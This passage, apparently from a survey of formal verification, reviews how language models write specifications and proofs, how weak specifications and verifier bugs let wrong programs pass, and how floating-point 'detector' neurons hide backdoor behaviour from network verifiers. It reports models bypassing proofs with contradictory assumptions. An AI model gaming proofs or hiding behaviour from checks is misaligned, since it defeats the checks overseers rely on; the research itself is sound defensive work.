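If the existing code has no postconditions, the model has to write them as well as the invariants, and mistakes in postconditions are more dangerous. Dafny checks every invariant, so a wrong one only makes the proof fail, but a wrong postcondition passes if the code satisfies it. A model that derives postconditions from the code can therefore specify a bug as correct behavior, as can a tool that infers invariants from recorded runs.

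### Finding a proof for a given specification

Bursuc and colleagues use the term "vericoding" for generating verified code from a formal specification. Their September 2025 benchmark contains 12,504 specifications. They tested nine models on more than 2,000 tasks in each of three languages, usually with five attempts per task. In the headline results, at least one of the nine models solved 82 per cent of the tasks in Dafny, 44 per cent in Verus and 27 per cent in Lean. The best single model in each language solved considerably fewer.

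These scores don't show that Dafny is that much easier, because the mix of tasks and the strength of the specifications differ between languages. In *ALGOVERI*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) wrote specifications with the same meaning in all three languages for 77 classical algorithms, such as balanced search trees and maximum flow. These algorithms are also harder to verify. For example, a model needs an invariant about the entire tree to verify an insertion into a balanced tree, whereas it can verify a single step of that insertion by reasoning about a few nodes.

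| | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vericoding benchmark, any of nine models | 82.2% | 44.3% | 26.8% |
| Vericoding benchmark, best single model | 67.5% | 30.9% | 17.9% |
| AlgoVeri, Gemini 3 Flash, verified | 55.8% | 26.0% | 9.1% |
| AlgoVeri, Gemini 3 Flash, verified and accepted by a judge | 40.3% | 24.7% | 7.8% |
| AlgoVeri, GPT-5.3 Codex, verified | 49.4% | 14.3% | 23.4% |
| AlgoVeri, GPT-5.3 Codex, verified and accepted by a judge | 42.9% | 11.7% | 11.7% |

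Gemini had 15 rounds of repair and GPT-5.3 Codex had eight. The judge, another language model, rejected programs that bypassed the proof with a contradictory assumption and programs that used a simpler algorithm than the task named. Bubble sort, for instance, satisfies any specification of sorting that doesn't mention running time. Such a program may be slow, but its results are correct, so the lower figures understate how often the models proved what the specification required.

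More recent work suggests that proofs are becoming easier to obtain. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) report in *AUXSPEC* that AI agents proved in Lean that the programs for 300 LeetCode problems meet their specifications, after people had corrected 22 of the problems. A typical proof had about 160 lines. The agents didn't work within a benchmark's fixed budget, so this result isn't directly comparable with the scores in the table.

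### Specifications that wrong programs satisfy

A specification of sorting that requires only an output in increasing order is too weak, because a program that always returns an empty list meets it. Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *claimcheck*, point out that such a program would still pass verification. Adding one more condition may not be enough:

| The output must be in increasing order and | A wrong program that still passes |
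|---|---|
| (nothing else) | Returns an empty list |
| have the same length as the input | Returns that many zeros |
| have the same length and contain only elements of the input | Repeats the smallest element |
| have the same length and contain every element of the input and no others | Turns 2, 2, 5 into 2, 5, 5 |
| contain each element exactly as often as the input does | None |

A specification is vacuous if it requires so little that wrong programs satisfy it. The precondition can also cause this, as with `requires false`, where Dafny accepts any method body because no call is permitted.

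People also write such specifications. Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Type-checking*, reproduce one from a published Lean benchmark. It concerns the area $r$ of a triangle with base $a$ and height $h$:

$$a = 0\ \Rightarrow\ \big(r = 0\ \land\ (a \ne 0 \Rightarrow 2r/a = h)\big)$$

The brackets are in the wrong place. The whole condition applies only when $a = 0$, so for a base of 2 and a height of 3 the program may return 999 instead of 3. The formula was meant to be

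$$(a = 0 \Rightarrow r = 0)\ \land\ (a \ne 0 \Rightarrow 2r/a = h)$$

### Verified programs without a postcondition

In *Verified but Vacuous* (2026), Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues measured how much a reported verification rate can miss. They reproduced a pipeline that Yue Li and two colleagues published in 2025, in which a language model writes a Dafny program, Dafny checks it, and a compiler translates it into Python. With Claude Opus 4.7, they generated ten programs for each of the 164 problems in HumanEval, a collection of short programming tasks.

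Dafny accepted 99.1 per cent of the programs. Vempaty and colleagues then checked whether each accepted program had at least one postcondition that named a predicate or function defined in its specification. Only 1.9 per cent did, while 3.4 per cent had postconditions that named neither and 94.7 per cent had no postcondition. On two collections of harder problems, between 2 and 3 per cent of the accepted programs passed the check, and about nine in ten had no postcondition.

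The example in the pipeline's prompt explains much of this. It shows a method without a postcondition, followed by a main program that lists expected results. Dafny assumes those results during verification and checks them only when the program runs. Dafny still proves that a program of this form, for example, terminates and doesn't read outside an array, but not that it returns the right answer. Even so, 92.6 per cent of the generated programs passed HumanEval's tests. Vempaty and colleagues blame the way people report verification rates, not the pipeline. They tested only one model, and another might follow the example less closely.

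The 1.9 per cent figure doesn't mean that the other 98.1 per cent of specifications were empty. For a method that should double a number, the postcondition `r == 2 * x` describes the result completely but fails the check because it names no separate predicate. A postcondition that refers to a predicate defined as `true` passes the check but places no constraint on the result. The check only shows whether the program follows a convention that the model was never asked to follow in this pipeline. The 94.7 per cent figure is stronger evidence, because a method without a postcondition has no stated result for Dafny to prove.

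Vempaty and colleagues enforced the convention in their own pipeline, VCG, which translates verified Dafny into Rust and rejects any component whose postconditions don't refer to the specification. Some fully verified programs still failed hidden tests, 124 of 1,080 (11.48 per cent) on one benchmark and 229 of 1,545 (14.82 per cent) on another. A weak specification is one possible cause. For example, a predicate called `MaxCorrect` might require only that the result is not negative, and a method that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 would then pass verification. The translation into Rust, the code that runs the tests, or the tests themselves could also cause failures, and the experiment doesn't separate these causes.

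### Running the specification on good and bad outputs

Testers can check a specification much as they would a program, by pairing an input with a correct output, which the specification should accept, and then with a wrong output, which it should reject. For the input 3, 1, 2, a sorting specification that is too weak might correctly accept 1, 2, 3 but also wrongly accept the empty list.

Post2Exe, a check of this kind, turns a postcondition into an executable function and runs it on both sorts of output. Vempaty and colleagues applied it to the 1,316 VCG programs that had passed both Dafny and the hidden tests on their second benchmark. Only 535 of them, or 41 per cent, passed both Post2Exe and a check of the precondition. Most of the others probably had correct code but a faulty specification, which the hidden tests could not reveal because they tested only the code.

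Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, built a larger test from 581 problems on the programming-contest site Codeforces. A model reads the problem and writes a precondition and a postcondition for Verus. One of the paper's simpler examples asks for the first position of a number $k$ in a sorted array, counting from 0, or −1 if $k$ isn't there:

| Test | Example | The specification should |
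|---|---|---|
| Valid input | 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 | Accept it |
| Invalid input | 3, 2, 3 (not sorted) | Reject it |
| Correct output | −1 for $k = 24$ in the valid array | Accept it |
| Wrong output | 3 for $k = 20$ in the valid array (should be 1) | Reject it |

Many of the bad cases come from "hacks", inputs that contestants design to break programs that have passed the official tests. Each problem has on average 55 wrong outputs and 21 invalid inputs. The evaluator first uses Verus to try to decide each case. If Verus can't, the evaluator compiles the specification and runs it.

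With a budget of $2.50 and 75 minutes per problem, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a specification that passed every test on 77.8 per cent of the problems. GPT-5.3 Codex reached 57.8 per cent and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 51.1 per cent. Three open-weight models scored between 21 and 26 per cent, partly because many of their specifications didn't compile. If the tests had included only cases that a specification should accept, GPT-5.3 Codex would have scored 76.6 per cent, so almost a fifth of its specifications accepted everything they should but also something they shouldn't.

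Writing the specification can be harder than writing the program. Agarwal and colleagues looked at 187 problems for which GPT-5.3 Codex had written a wrong specification. The same model solved 153 of them in Python.

Newer models were tested on different problems and in another language, so their results don't show whether models have improved. Wang and colleagues tested models on their 300 LeetCode problems in Lean. Claude Opus 5 produced an acceptable specification at the first attempt 57.7 per cent of the time, and at least once in four attempts for 81.3 per cent of the problems. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 29.8 and 59.7 per cent. A much smaller open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, which the researchers had trained for this task, scored 65.7 and 84.3 per cent. Its training on similar problems in the same format gave it an advantage, but it also beat Claude Opus 5 at the first attempt on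 Verina, a benchmark by other researchers, by 84.5 to 77.8 per cent.

Lean can't directly run every postcondition, because some refer to infinitely many values. Wang and colleagues therefore pair such a postcondition with an executable version, and a proof shows that the two agree on all valid inputs. Such proofs exposed errors in 31 of 3,037 problems that had passed all the tests and language-model checks. But both versions can contain the same misunderstanding, and human reviewers found this in nine of the 300 test problems.

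Tests can also miss a faulty precondition. Nair and colleagues constructed a specification whose postcondition accepted every correct output and rejected every wrong one, but whose precondition excluded every input the program had to handle, so a verifier would accept any program for it. In their experiments, 469 specifications didn't pass the tests, but 357 of them had run into errors in the testing software, so the results don't show whether those 357 were wrong.

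### Changing the program

Mutation introduces a bug into the program and leaves the specification unchanged. If someone changes `a[k] > m` to `a[k] < m` in `FindMax`, the method returns the smallest number, and Dafny should reject it. If the only postcondition were that `m` is an entry of the array, Dafny could still prove the changed version correct, which would show that the specification doesn't distinguish the largest entry from the smallest.

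A change that leaves the program's behaviour the same gives the tester no information about the specification. For example, `FindMax` still returns the largest number with `a[k] >= m`, so a good specification should accept the changed program. A failed proof is also ambiguous, because the changed program may just need different invariants.

AlphaVerus, which translates Dafny programs into Verus and improves the translations with verifier feedback, uses a more aggressive version of this method. According to Amster and colleagues, it tries to write a trivial program that satisfies the specification, such as one that returns an empty list. If it succeeds, the specification is too weak.

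Zhao and colleagues changed the specification instead. For some of their hardest problems, they removed one condition at a time and showed that each removal would allow unwanted behaviour. This proves that every condition is needed, but not that the conditions together are sufficient.

### Translating the specification back into English

Amster and colleagues' tool, claimcheck, uses one language model to translate the specification into English without access to the user's request, and another to compare the translation with the request. It needs neither test cases nor a program. Suppose a user wants to remove the front element of an array, but the Dafny postcondition requires the result to equal `a[0..a.Length - 1]`. The first model translates this as everything except the last element, which makes the mismatch obvious. Monty, the tool for Java assertions described earlier, uses the same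 idea.

The researchers tested claimcheck on 3,234 pairs of a requirement and a formal statement. Some statements were faulty, and about a third had been rewritten with their meaning unchanged, so that a model couldn't score well by rejecting every edited statement. All 182 faulty pairs in the Dafny part passed verification. Each score below is the mean of the share of faithful statements a method accepts and the share of faulty ones it rejects.

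| Method | Dafny | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model compares both texts directly | 84.0% | 79.7% | 81.5% | 79.6% |
| The same, with a list of harmless rewrites and typical errors | 88.9% | 83.2% | 85.3% | 83.0% |
| claimcheck | 93.1% | 87.9% | 91.3% | 88.0% |

The score fell by up to three points when the translating model could see the user's request, because the translation tended to repeat what the user wanted.

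Most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. In Lean, claimcheck missed almost 12 per cent of the faulty statements, while the direct comparison with the list missed 4 per cent, so someone who cares mainly about catching errors might prefer the direct comparison. Gemini 3.7 Flash, a stronger judge, scored 91 to 95 per cent with a direct comparison, and back-translation brought it no clear benefit over a direct comparison with the list.

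The test statements were short, and many of the faults were as obvious as a negated theorem. On the harder Codeforces problems, GPT-5.3 Codex judged its own specifications and approved 49 of the 191 that the tests had shown to be wrong. The model compared the texts directly, so the result doesn't measure back-translation, but it shows that a language model's approval can't replace the tests.

### Comparing with a reference specification

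If someone has already written a trusted specification $S$, a tool can try to prove that the new one, $S'$, means the same:

$$S \Rightarrow S' \quad\text{and}\quad S' \Rightarrow S$$

A proof that a generated specification is equivalent to a reference is strong evidence that it captures the requirement, but the two may still be equivalent if an automatic search finds no proof. For the task of adding two integers, Nair and colleagues compared the generated condition $r = x + y$ with the reference $r - x - y = 0$. The search found no proof, although simple algebra shows that the two are equivalent.

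Similarity scores compare the symbols or structure of two formulas. They can always be computed, but they can be misleading. A specification of the integer square root scored only 0.435 out of 1 for structure, although the tool proved it equivalent to the reference specification. In the triangle example, the generated specification was correct for non-negative lengths, yet it shared most of its symbols with a reference that allowed almost any answer.

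The reference can be wrong in other cases too. Zhao and colleagues cite a report by the company Harmonic that 10 per cent of the specifications in Verina contained errors. Outside benchmarks, there is usually no reference, because a user with a trusted specification wouldn't need a model to write one.

### Human review

People can review specifications without reading the proofs, as experts did for AlphaProof Code. Review can reveal problems that automatic checks have missed. When Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful vericoding results, they judged about 9 per cent of the specifications too weak and another 15 per cent poorly translated, so those proofs, though valid, were for different tasks from the ones intended.

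Wang and colleagues reviewed 100 specifications from their trained models that had passed the tests and the language-model judges, and confirmed that 90 were correct. The other ten were all wrong about which inputs count as valid, an error that is easy to overlook because ordinary examples use valid inputs.

A careful reviewer can miss errors too. One of the researchers checked every component of the 300 test problems against the original descriptions and found faults in 21 of the problems. AI agents later exposed a fault in another problem when they tried to prove the programs correct.

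## What must be trusted besides the proof

The trusted base of a proof is everything that must be correct for the proof to establish its conclusion. In the drug-dosing system described earlier, it includes Marabou, because Rocq accepts Marabou's result about the network without checking it. If a bug in Marabou made that result wrong, the safety theorem might not protect the patient, even if Rocq had no bugs.

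| | Verified network | Verified program |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | The property file | The specification |
| Description of the artifact | The network's weights, usually with real-number arithmetic | A definition of the programming language or the processor's instructions |
| Checking tool | The verifier and the solvers and libraries it uses | The proof assistant's kernel and any added axioms, or an SMT solver |
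| Software and hardware in use | The library that runs the network, its number format and the processor | The compiler (if the proof is about source code), the operating system and the processor |
| Outside world | Physics and sensors | The behaviour of users, devices and other programs |

### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers usually run networks in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a limited number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. In the common 64-bit format, the next number after $2^{53}$ (about 9 quadrillion) is $2^{53} + 2$. The result of a sum can therefore depend on the order of addition:

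$$(2^{53} + 1) - 2^{53} = 0, \qquad (2^{53} - 2^{53}) + 1 = 1$$

In the first sum, the computer rounds $2^{53} + 1$ back to $2^{53}$ and loses the 1. With real numbers, both sums equal 1.

Most verifiers prove properties of the network as a function on real numbers, so their proofs may not hold for the rounded numbers that a computer produces. The rounding can vary with the order in which each neuron adds its products, and that order can depend on the software library, the hardware and the number of inputs processed at once.

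In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) looked for cases where this difference matters. They used MIPVerify, the mixed-integer verifier by Tjeng and colleagues, on two image classifiers. They dimmed each test image until MIPVerify only just certified that no permitted change would alter the label. Then they took the permitted image closest to being misclassified and made many tiny random changes to it, looking for a version that the real software would misclassify.

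The tests covered 32 images from each of two collections on five implementations of the network, for a total of 320 cases. Of these, 82 produced an image that contradicted MIPVerify's claim. Such images turned up in 32 of the 64 cases on the fastest but least accurate implementation, and in 50 of the 256 cases on the other four.

The researchers chose brightness levels at the edge of what MIPVerify would accept, so these figures don't mean that a quarter of all verified images are unsafe. In the hardest case they solved, the correct label's score had led by only 0.00032 before the random changes. CROWN, whose bounds are looser, did not certify any of the dimmed digit images as robust. Jia and Rinard had to design a special network to get a false robustness result from CROWN.

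In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity produced a much larger effect with specially designed networks. They added a "detector" neuron to a digit classifier. One version adds 512 ones, then $2^{53}$, then $-2^{53}$, which gives 512. If $2^{53}$ comes first, each added 1 is lost to rounding and the result is 0. That 0 switches on a hidden part of the network that changes its answers, and the classifier's accuracy falls from 98.11 to 0.11 per cent.

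The researchers built three detectors for the order of addition and two for the number format (32 or 64 bits). They ran the order-sensitive networks in eight environments that differed in library, processor and batch size. They also ran eight verifiers in ten configurations, each on 100 images.

| What the detector responds to | Where the hidden behaviour appeared | Verifier configurations that missed it |
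|---|---|---|
| Number format | In the targeted format | 10 of 10 |
| Order of addition, easiest to detect | 5 of 8 environments | 0 of 10 |
| Order of addition, harder | 1 of 8 environments | 6 of 10 |
| Order of addition, hardest | 0 of 8 environments | 10 of 10 |

With the easiest order detector, the network failed on a graphics processor running PyTorch when it received images one at a time, but worked normally when it received ten at a time.

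Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce such a detector. The danger is greatest when someone receives a network from an untrusted supplier and relies on a verifier to decide whether to use it.

### How verifiers can allow for rounding

Outward rounding replaces each result with an interval, rounding the lower limit down and the upper limit up. For the first sum above, $2^{53} + 1$ lies between $2^{53}$ and $2^{53} + 2$, so the final interval runs from 0 to 2 and contains both possible answers. But if the verifier adds in the second order, every step is exact, so the interval contains only 1 and misses the 0 that a computer using the first order would produce.

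Outward rounding always covers the real-number result, but it may not cover the result that the computer in use produces. If that computer always adds in the same order, the verifier can use that order too. If the order varies, the verifier has to find an order that covers the extreme results. Szász and his colleagues suspect that this problem is NP-hard in general, and they knew of no verifier that was sound for systems with a varying order.

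A bit-precise model, like the one described earlier for quantized networks, avoids the problem. Jia and Rinard note that SMT solvers can in principle model floating-point numbers exactly too, but that practical network verifiers use inexact arithmetic because it is faster. Integers are easier to handle because the order of addition doesn't change their sum, provided nothing overflows.

Jia and Rinard also suggest limiting the values a network can use. Suppose every weight and every neuron's output is a multiple of 0.1. Then each exact sum of products is a multiple of 0.01. If the computer's error in the sum is always less than 0.005, rounding the result to the nearest 0.01 gives the exact answer on every machine. But the developer has to build the network with this restriction, which may make it less accurate.

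A simpler idea is to leave a safety margin, for example by verifying a network for changes of up to 0.1 but claiming robustness only up to 0.09999. This probably prevents many mistakes on ordinary networks, but it guarantees nothing unless someone has also proved a limit on the rounding error. The network for which CROWN gave a wrong result, for instance, could be given a final step that multiplies its scores by 10 million, which would turn a tiny rounding error into a clear change of label.

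Rounding also makes it harder to judge counterexamples. Earlier network-verification competitions accepted inputs that slightly broke the stated limits, so two tools could give opposite answers about the same property and both be right. Ladner and colleagues report that in 2026 every input had to meet the limits exactly, and that the organisers ran each one on a fixed version of the software. They acknowledge that a counterexample very close to the limit may still be valid on one computer and invalid on another.

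### Programming errors in verifiers

False proofs can also have causes other than rounding. In the 2023 competition, Marabou reported that it had proved every property in a benchmark of vision transformers. No other tool found a counterexample, but a problem with an external solver had made the results unsound, as was later discovered. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) cites this case to show that comparing tools is not enough when none of them can find a counterexample.

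In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools received at least one penalty, though not every penalty was for a false proof.

Problems with known answers can expose false proofs. The competition's SAT ReLU benchmark contains 100 random logic formulas turned into networks, much like the formula about two pumps. Half of the formulas have a solution, and the organisers know which ones before any tool runs.

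SoundnessBench hides counterexamples in networks that look more like ordinary classifiers. Zhou and colleagues chose an input near the edge of each permitted region and trained the network to misclassify it by a small margin while resisting attacks everywhere else. They kept only the counterexamples that strong automated attacks failed to find, which left 206 in 26 small networks. Any claimed proof that a network classifies every input in one of these regions correctly must be wrong.

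Most of the time, the tested verifiers neither found the hidden counterexample nor claimed a proof. But α,β-CROWN made ten false claims of proof in one of its two modes and seven in the other, while NeuralSAT made ten and four. The 2023 version of Marabou made 29. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou made none, though neither supported the two vision transformers on which the 2023 version made 19 of its false claims.

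The α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT errors came from auto_LiRPA, a library that both tools use. The bug was in its handling of average pooling, which replaces each small block of an image with its average. The code was written as if neighbouring blocks never overlap or leave gaps, but in these networks that wasn't true. Two tools that agree may share a bug, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. The developers fixed the library after Zhou and colleagues sent them the test cases. Nobody has established the cause of Marabou's errors.

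### Certificates that another program can check

A counterexample is easy to check, but a claim that none exists needs a different kind of evidence, a certificate that records why the search could not succeed. Take two inequalities:

$$x - 2y \le 1, \qquad -2x + 4y \le -6$$

Multiplying the first inequality by 2 and adding the second cancels all the variables and leaves $0 \le -4$, which is false, so the inequalities have no common solution. The certificate consists of the multipliers 2 and 1. A solver may need a long search to find such numbers, but a checker only has to confirm that they are not negative, multiply and add. Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a system of linear inequalities like this one has no solution.

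ReLU neurons require a tree of such certificates. For $N(x) = \text{ReLU}(x+1) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(x)$ and the limit 1, a violation required $x > 2h$, where $h$ is the output of the second neuron. The tree has one branch for each state of that neuron:

- If the neuron is on, then $h = x$ and $x \ge 0$. The violation becomes $-x > 0$, and adding $x \ge 0$ gives $0 > 0$.
- If the neuron is off, then $h = 0$ and $x \le 0$. The violation becomes $x > 0$, and adding $-x \ge 0$ again gives $0 > 0$.

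The checker also has to confirm that the branches cover every case. Isac, Barrett and colleagues added this method to Marabou in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022). On the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, recording the proofs increased running time by 5.7 per cent on average, and checking them was usually much faster than solving the original problem. But a proof can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, because every case split adds branches (*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, 2025). Wu and colleagues also report that certificates are available for only some of Marabou's features.

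The checker can have bugs too. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) presents a checker for Marabou's proof trees, built in the proof assistant Imandra so that the checker itself can be proved correct. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) explain in *PICID* that this checker works only for small networks because it doesn't support some of the basic shortcuts that verifiers use.

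The tool PICID combines Marabou with a SAT solver and writes its proofs in a standard format called Alethe. A separate program, Carcara, checks them with exact arithmetic. Nobody has formally verified Carcara, but it is much smaller than PICID, and users can also translate the proofs into the proof assistant Isabelle. Carcara accepted more than 99 per cent of PICID's proofs. PICID gave one unsound answer in the tests, and its proof could be used to identify steps that might have caused the error.

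PICID's certificates cover only the steps after Marabou has turned the network and the property into equations and simplified them. If that earlier work drops a neuron or changes a limit, the certificate may be a valid proof about the wrong network. The certificate also proves a property of the network computed in exact real-number arithmetic, while the deployed network rounds its results.

The yearly competition doesn't yet require certificates, though Ladner and colleagues name this as a long-term goal.

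### Kernels, axioms and models of code

Lean and Rocq also separate searching for a proof from checking it. A bug in the search program may waste time, but it can't make a false theorem pass unless the kernel, which checks the proof, also has a bug.

Kernel bugs occur. Rocq's developers keep a public list of past errors that could let someone prove a false statement. Using a second, independently written checker reduces this risk. Bugs also occur in other parts of a proof assistant, such as the buffer overflow in Lean's runtime described earlier.

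A more common danger is an added axiom, a statement that the kernel accepts without proof. Suppose a program uses 32-bit integers that wrap around, and someone adds the axiom that $x + 1 > x$ for every such integer. When $x$ is the largest integer, 2,147,483,647, the definition of addition makes $x + 1$ equal to −2,147,483,648. The axiom therefore contradicts the definition, and a contradiction can be used to prove anything, including that a faulty program is correct. Both Lean and Rocq can list the axioms a theorem depends on, so a reviewer can look for unexpected ones. In Lean, the list also shows whether a proof is unfinished, because the placeholder for a missing proof appears there as an axiom.

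An error in the machine model is harder to spot because it looks like an ordinary definition. If the model wrongly defined the signed comparison `bge` as an unsigned one, for example, the kernel would accept a proof that the faulty version of `lookup` never reads outside the array. To find such mistakes, engineers can run the same instructions on the model and on a real processor and compare the results.

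Models of source code can be wrong too, especially when a language model writes them. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, describe a benchmark in which researchers asked Claude for a formal model of Etcd, a database that uses the Raft protocol to keep its copies in agreement. Claude returned essentially the model from the original Raft paper. This model passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. In the same benchmark, models written by leading AI systems scored nearly 100 per cent for correct syntax but only about 46 per cent for agreement with the real code.

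Tolmach and Klaus recommend a mechanical translator, ideally with a proof that it preserves the program's meaning, like the one for the compiler CompCert. Their employer, Runtime Verification, sells formal verification, but their argument doesn't depend on this. Correcting a faulty translation rule fixes every translation that uses it, whereas a language model's error may appear in one output and not the next. An easier but weaker check is to run the translation and the original program on the same generated inputs and compare the results.

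### The model of the physical system

A proof checker's kernel cannot check whether the equations that model an aircraft, a road or a patient are true. Rocq can confirm that the dosing theorem follows from Sirman and colleagues' equations, but how well those equations describe a patient can only be determined by measurement.

More accurate models of vancomycin divide the body into several parts, but Sirman and colleagues used a single volume to make the proof manageable. Their equation makes removal of the drug proportional to its concentration, so adding up the doses separately gives the model's exact total. They call this total an over-approximation because, they say, it ignores that the body removes more of the drug when the concentration is higher, but the equation already includes that effect. The calculation therefore leaves no safety margin for errors in the patient's data.

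A wrong volume can therefore be as dangerous as the kidney damage described earlier. If the patient's true volume is 20 per cent smaller than the volume in the verifier's query, the 400-milligram dose from that example raises the concentration by up to 10 milligrams per litre instead of 8, which can take the total over the limit. The patient could then receive too much even if the network, the certificate and the Rocq proof were all correct.

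## What post hoc verification cannot establish

Even a flawless verifier with a perfect model of the physical world could not answer every question about a finished artifact. No general method exists for some questions, and others need too much computation. Some properties have no formal definition, and a supplier can hide behaviour that practical tests won't find.

### Rice's theorem

In 1936, Turing proved that no program can correctly decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose a checker $H$ could do this. Somebody could then write a program $D$ that reads the text of a program $p$, uses $H$ to predict whether $p$ stops when given its own text, and does the opposite of what $H$ predicts. When $D$ is given its own text, it runs forever if $H$ predicts that it stops, and stops if $H$ predicts that it runs forever, so $H$ is wrong either way.

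Henry Rice extended this result in 1953 to every property of a program's input-output behaviour, except trivial ones that all programs have or that none has. Let $f_p$ be the function that program $p$ computes, which is undefined on inputs where $p$ never stops. If the set $P$ contains some of these functions but not all of them, no program can correctly decide for every $p$ whether

$$f_p \in P$$

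The proof shows that such a checker would also solve Turing's problem. Assume that a program that never stops lacks the property. (If it has the property, the same argument works for the opposite property.) Choose some program $g$ that has the property. To find out whether $p$ stops on input $w$, write a new program $q$ that does two things with its own input $x$:

1. It runs $p$ on $w$ and ignores the result.
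2. It returns $g(x)$.

If $p$ stops on $w$, then $q$ behaves exactly like $g$ and has the property. If $p$ doesn't stop, $q$ never returns anything and lacks the property. A checker for the property could therefore be used to determine whether $p$ stops, which Turing showed is impossible in general. A similar argument works for many safety properties. For example, if the second step of $q$ is to send the secret key, then $q$ leaks the key exactly when $p$ stops.

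The theorem rules out a single procedure that gives the right answer for every program, but people can still prove properties of particular programs, as researchers did for the seL4 kernel. A sound verifier doesn't contradict the theorem, because it returns "unknown" or runs out of time on some programs.

Real computers have finite memory, so in principle a checker could run a program until it stops or repeats a state. But even one kilobyte of memory has $2^{8192}$ possible states, or about $10^{2466}$.

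### Networks, loops and transformers

Rice's theorem does not apply to a fixed feedforward network, because the network has no loops and performs the same number of operations on every input. A complete search of a ReLU network therefore always ends, although the verification problem is NP-complete and the search may take far too long.

When a neural network controls a machine, the two form a feedback loop, and the verification search may no longer be guaranteed to end. Such a system is called hybrid if it combines continuous motion with sudden switches, as a thermostat does. In 1995, Thomas Henzinger and his colleagues studied when an algorithm can determine whether a hybrid system can ever enter a given state. They found an algorithm for systems in which each variable's rate of change stays within fixed limits and the variable is reset whenever those limits change. For slightly more general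 classes, no algorithm can answer the question in every case.

A question about a ReLU controller in a loop with simple physics can be undecidable, even though every question about one call of the network is decidable. This is because a continuous variable can store a whole number of any size. Let $x = 2^{-n}$ stand for the number $n$. Halving $x$ adds one to $n$, doubling $x$ subtracts one, and $x = 1$ means that $n$ is zero. The loop can do the halving and doubling, and two such counters with a finite list of instructions are enough to imitate any computer program. Asking whether the system ever enters the mode "stop" is then the same as asking whether the program stops, which no algorithm can decide for every program.

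Physical noise makes this construction unrealistic. If $x$ is a position in metres, storing the number 100 means distinguishing distances of about $10^{-30}$ metres, which is far smaller than an atomic nucleus. Undecidability therefore limits what tools can guarantee for all mathematical models, but it seldom explains why a tool fails on a particular car. An invariant can still prove a particular loop safe for all time, as in the cart example.

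For transformers, input length has the same role as the loop. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, studied whether a transformer that classifies text accepts any input at all. They proved that this question is undecidable for a class of idealised transformers if the input can have any length. Most verification questions include this one, because a violation is an input that the transformer accepts but should not.

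Limiting the input length makes the question decidable, and so does fixed-width arithmetic, which every real computer uses. But with fixed-width arithmetic and no restriction on how word positions are encoded, the problem is NEXPTIME-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time. Sälzer and colleagues point out that their undecidability result still allows incomplete methods, which can prove some true properties but not others.

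### The distance to large language models

The largest network in the 2026 network-verification competition was VGG-16. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters, about 1,300 times as many, and Kimi K2, an open-weight model from 2025, has about a trillion. The competition's vision transformers, which are closer to language models in architecture, had at most 76,000 parameters, and the verifier α,β-CROWN could not prove or disprove all of the properties it was given for them.

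Memory is one obstacle. According to Ladner and colleagues, the largest graphics processor available to competitors had 24 gigabytes. At two bytes per parameter, GPT-3's weights alone need 350 gigabytes, before a verifier stores any bounds. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) applies techniques that developers use to train large models across many processors. These techniques can make room for a larger network but don't by themselves tighten the bounds.

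Loose bounds are the harder problem, and attention shows why. A transformer gives each item in its input a score $s_i$ and computes a weighted average of the items' values $v_i$:

$$\frac{\sum_i v_i\, e^{s_i}}{\sum_i e^{s_i}}$$

Softmax attention computes an average of values, weighted by their scores. If three items have values of 0, 4 and 10, and each score can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, a tool that bounds the numerator and denominator separately gets an upper limit of 12.7, although an average can't exceed its largest value, 10. The true maximum is 6.6, reached when the item worth 10 scores 1 and the others score 0. For fixed values, the extremes always occur with every score at one of its two limits. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) optimises this step exactly to tighten the bounds on transformers. In a deep model, however, the values also depend on the input, and errors from one layer carry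 into the next.

A chatbot also has far more possible inputs than a verifier could cover with small regions. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are $10^{5000}$ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens. Each token the model writes becomes part of its next input, so a property of a whole answer involves hundreds or thousands of runs of the model.

Published proofs about transformers therefore cover much narrower claims. In 2021, Gregory Bonaert and his colleagues proved that replacing words in a sentence with synonyms did not change how some classifiers labeled it. The interpretability-based proofs described earlier cover only tiny models and single layers of a small language model.

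Other researchers settle for weaker claims so that they can verify larger models. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) applies PCTL, the probabilistic logic used earlier for the robot on a grid, to a model's output over a limited number of steps. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) seeks an upper bound on the probability of an unsafe output instead of a proof that none exists. With plain random sampling, supporting a claim of fewer than one failure in a billion runs would take about three billion runs without a failure. A low average failure rate may also offer little protection against an attacker, who doesn't choose prompts at random.

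*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) relates types of transformer to simpler machines whose abilities mathematicians already understand. Such results can show what an architecture can compute, but not what a particular model has learned. None of this work proves that a property holds for everything a large language model might write.

### Properties without a formal definition

To prove that a network recognises every pedestrian, a verifier would need a precondition that describes all images containing a pedestrian, including people in wheelchairs, people in costumes and people half hidden by a van. Nobody has a formula over pixel values that does this, and a faster solver would not provide one. If a second network were used to decide which images contain a pedestrian, the proof would show only that the two networks agree.

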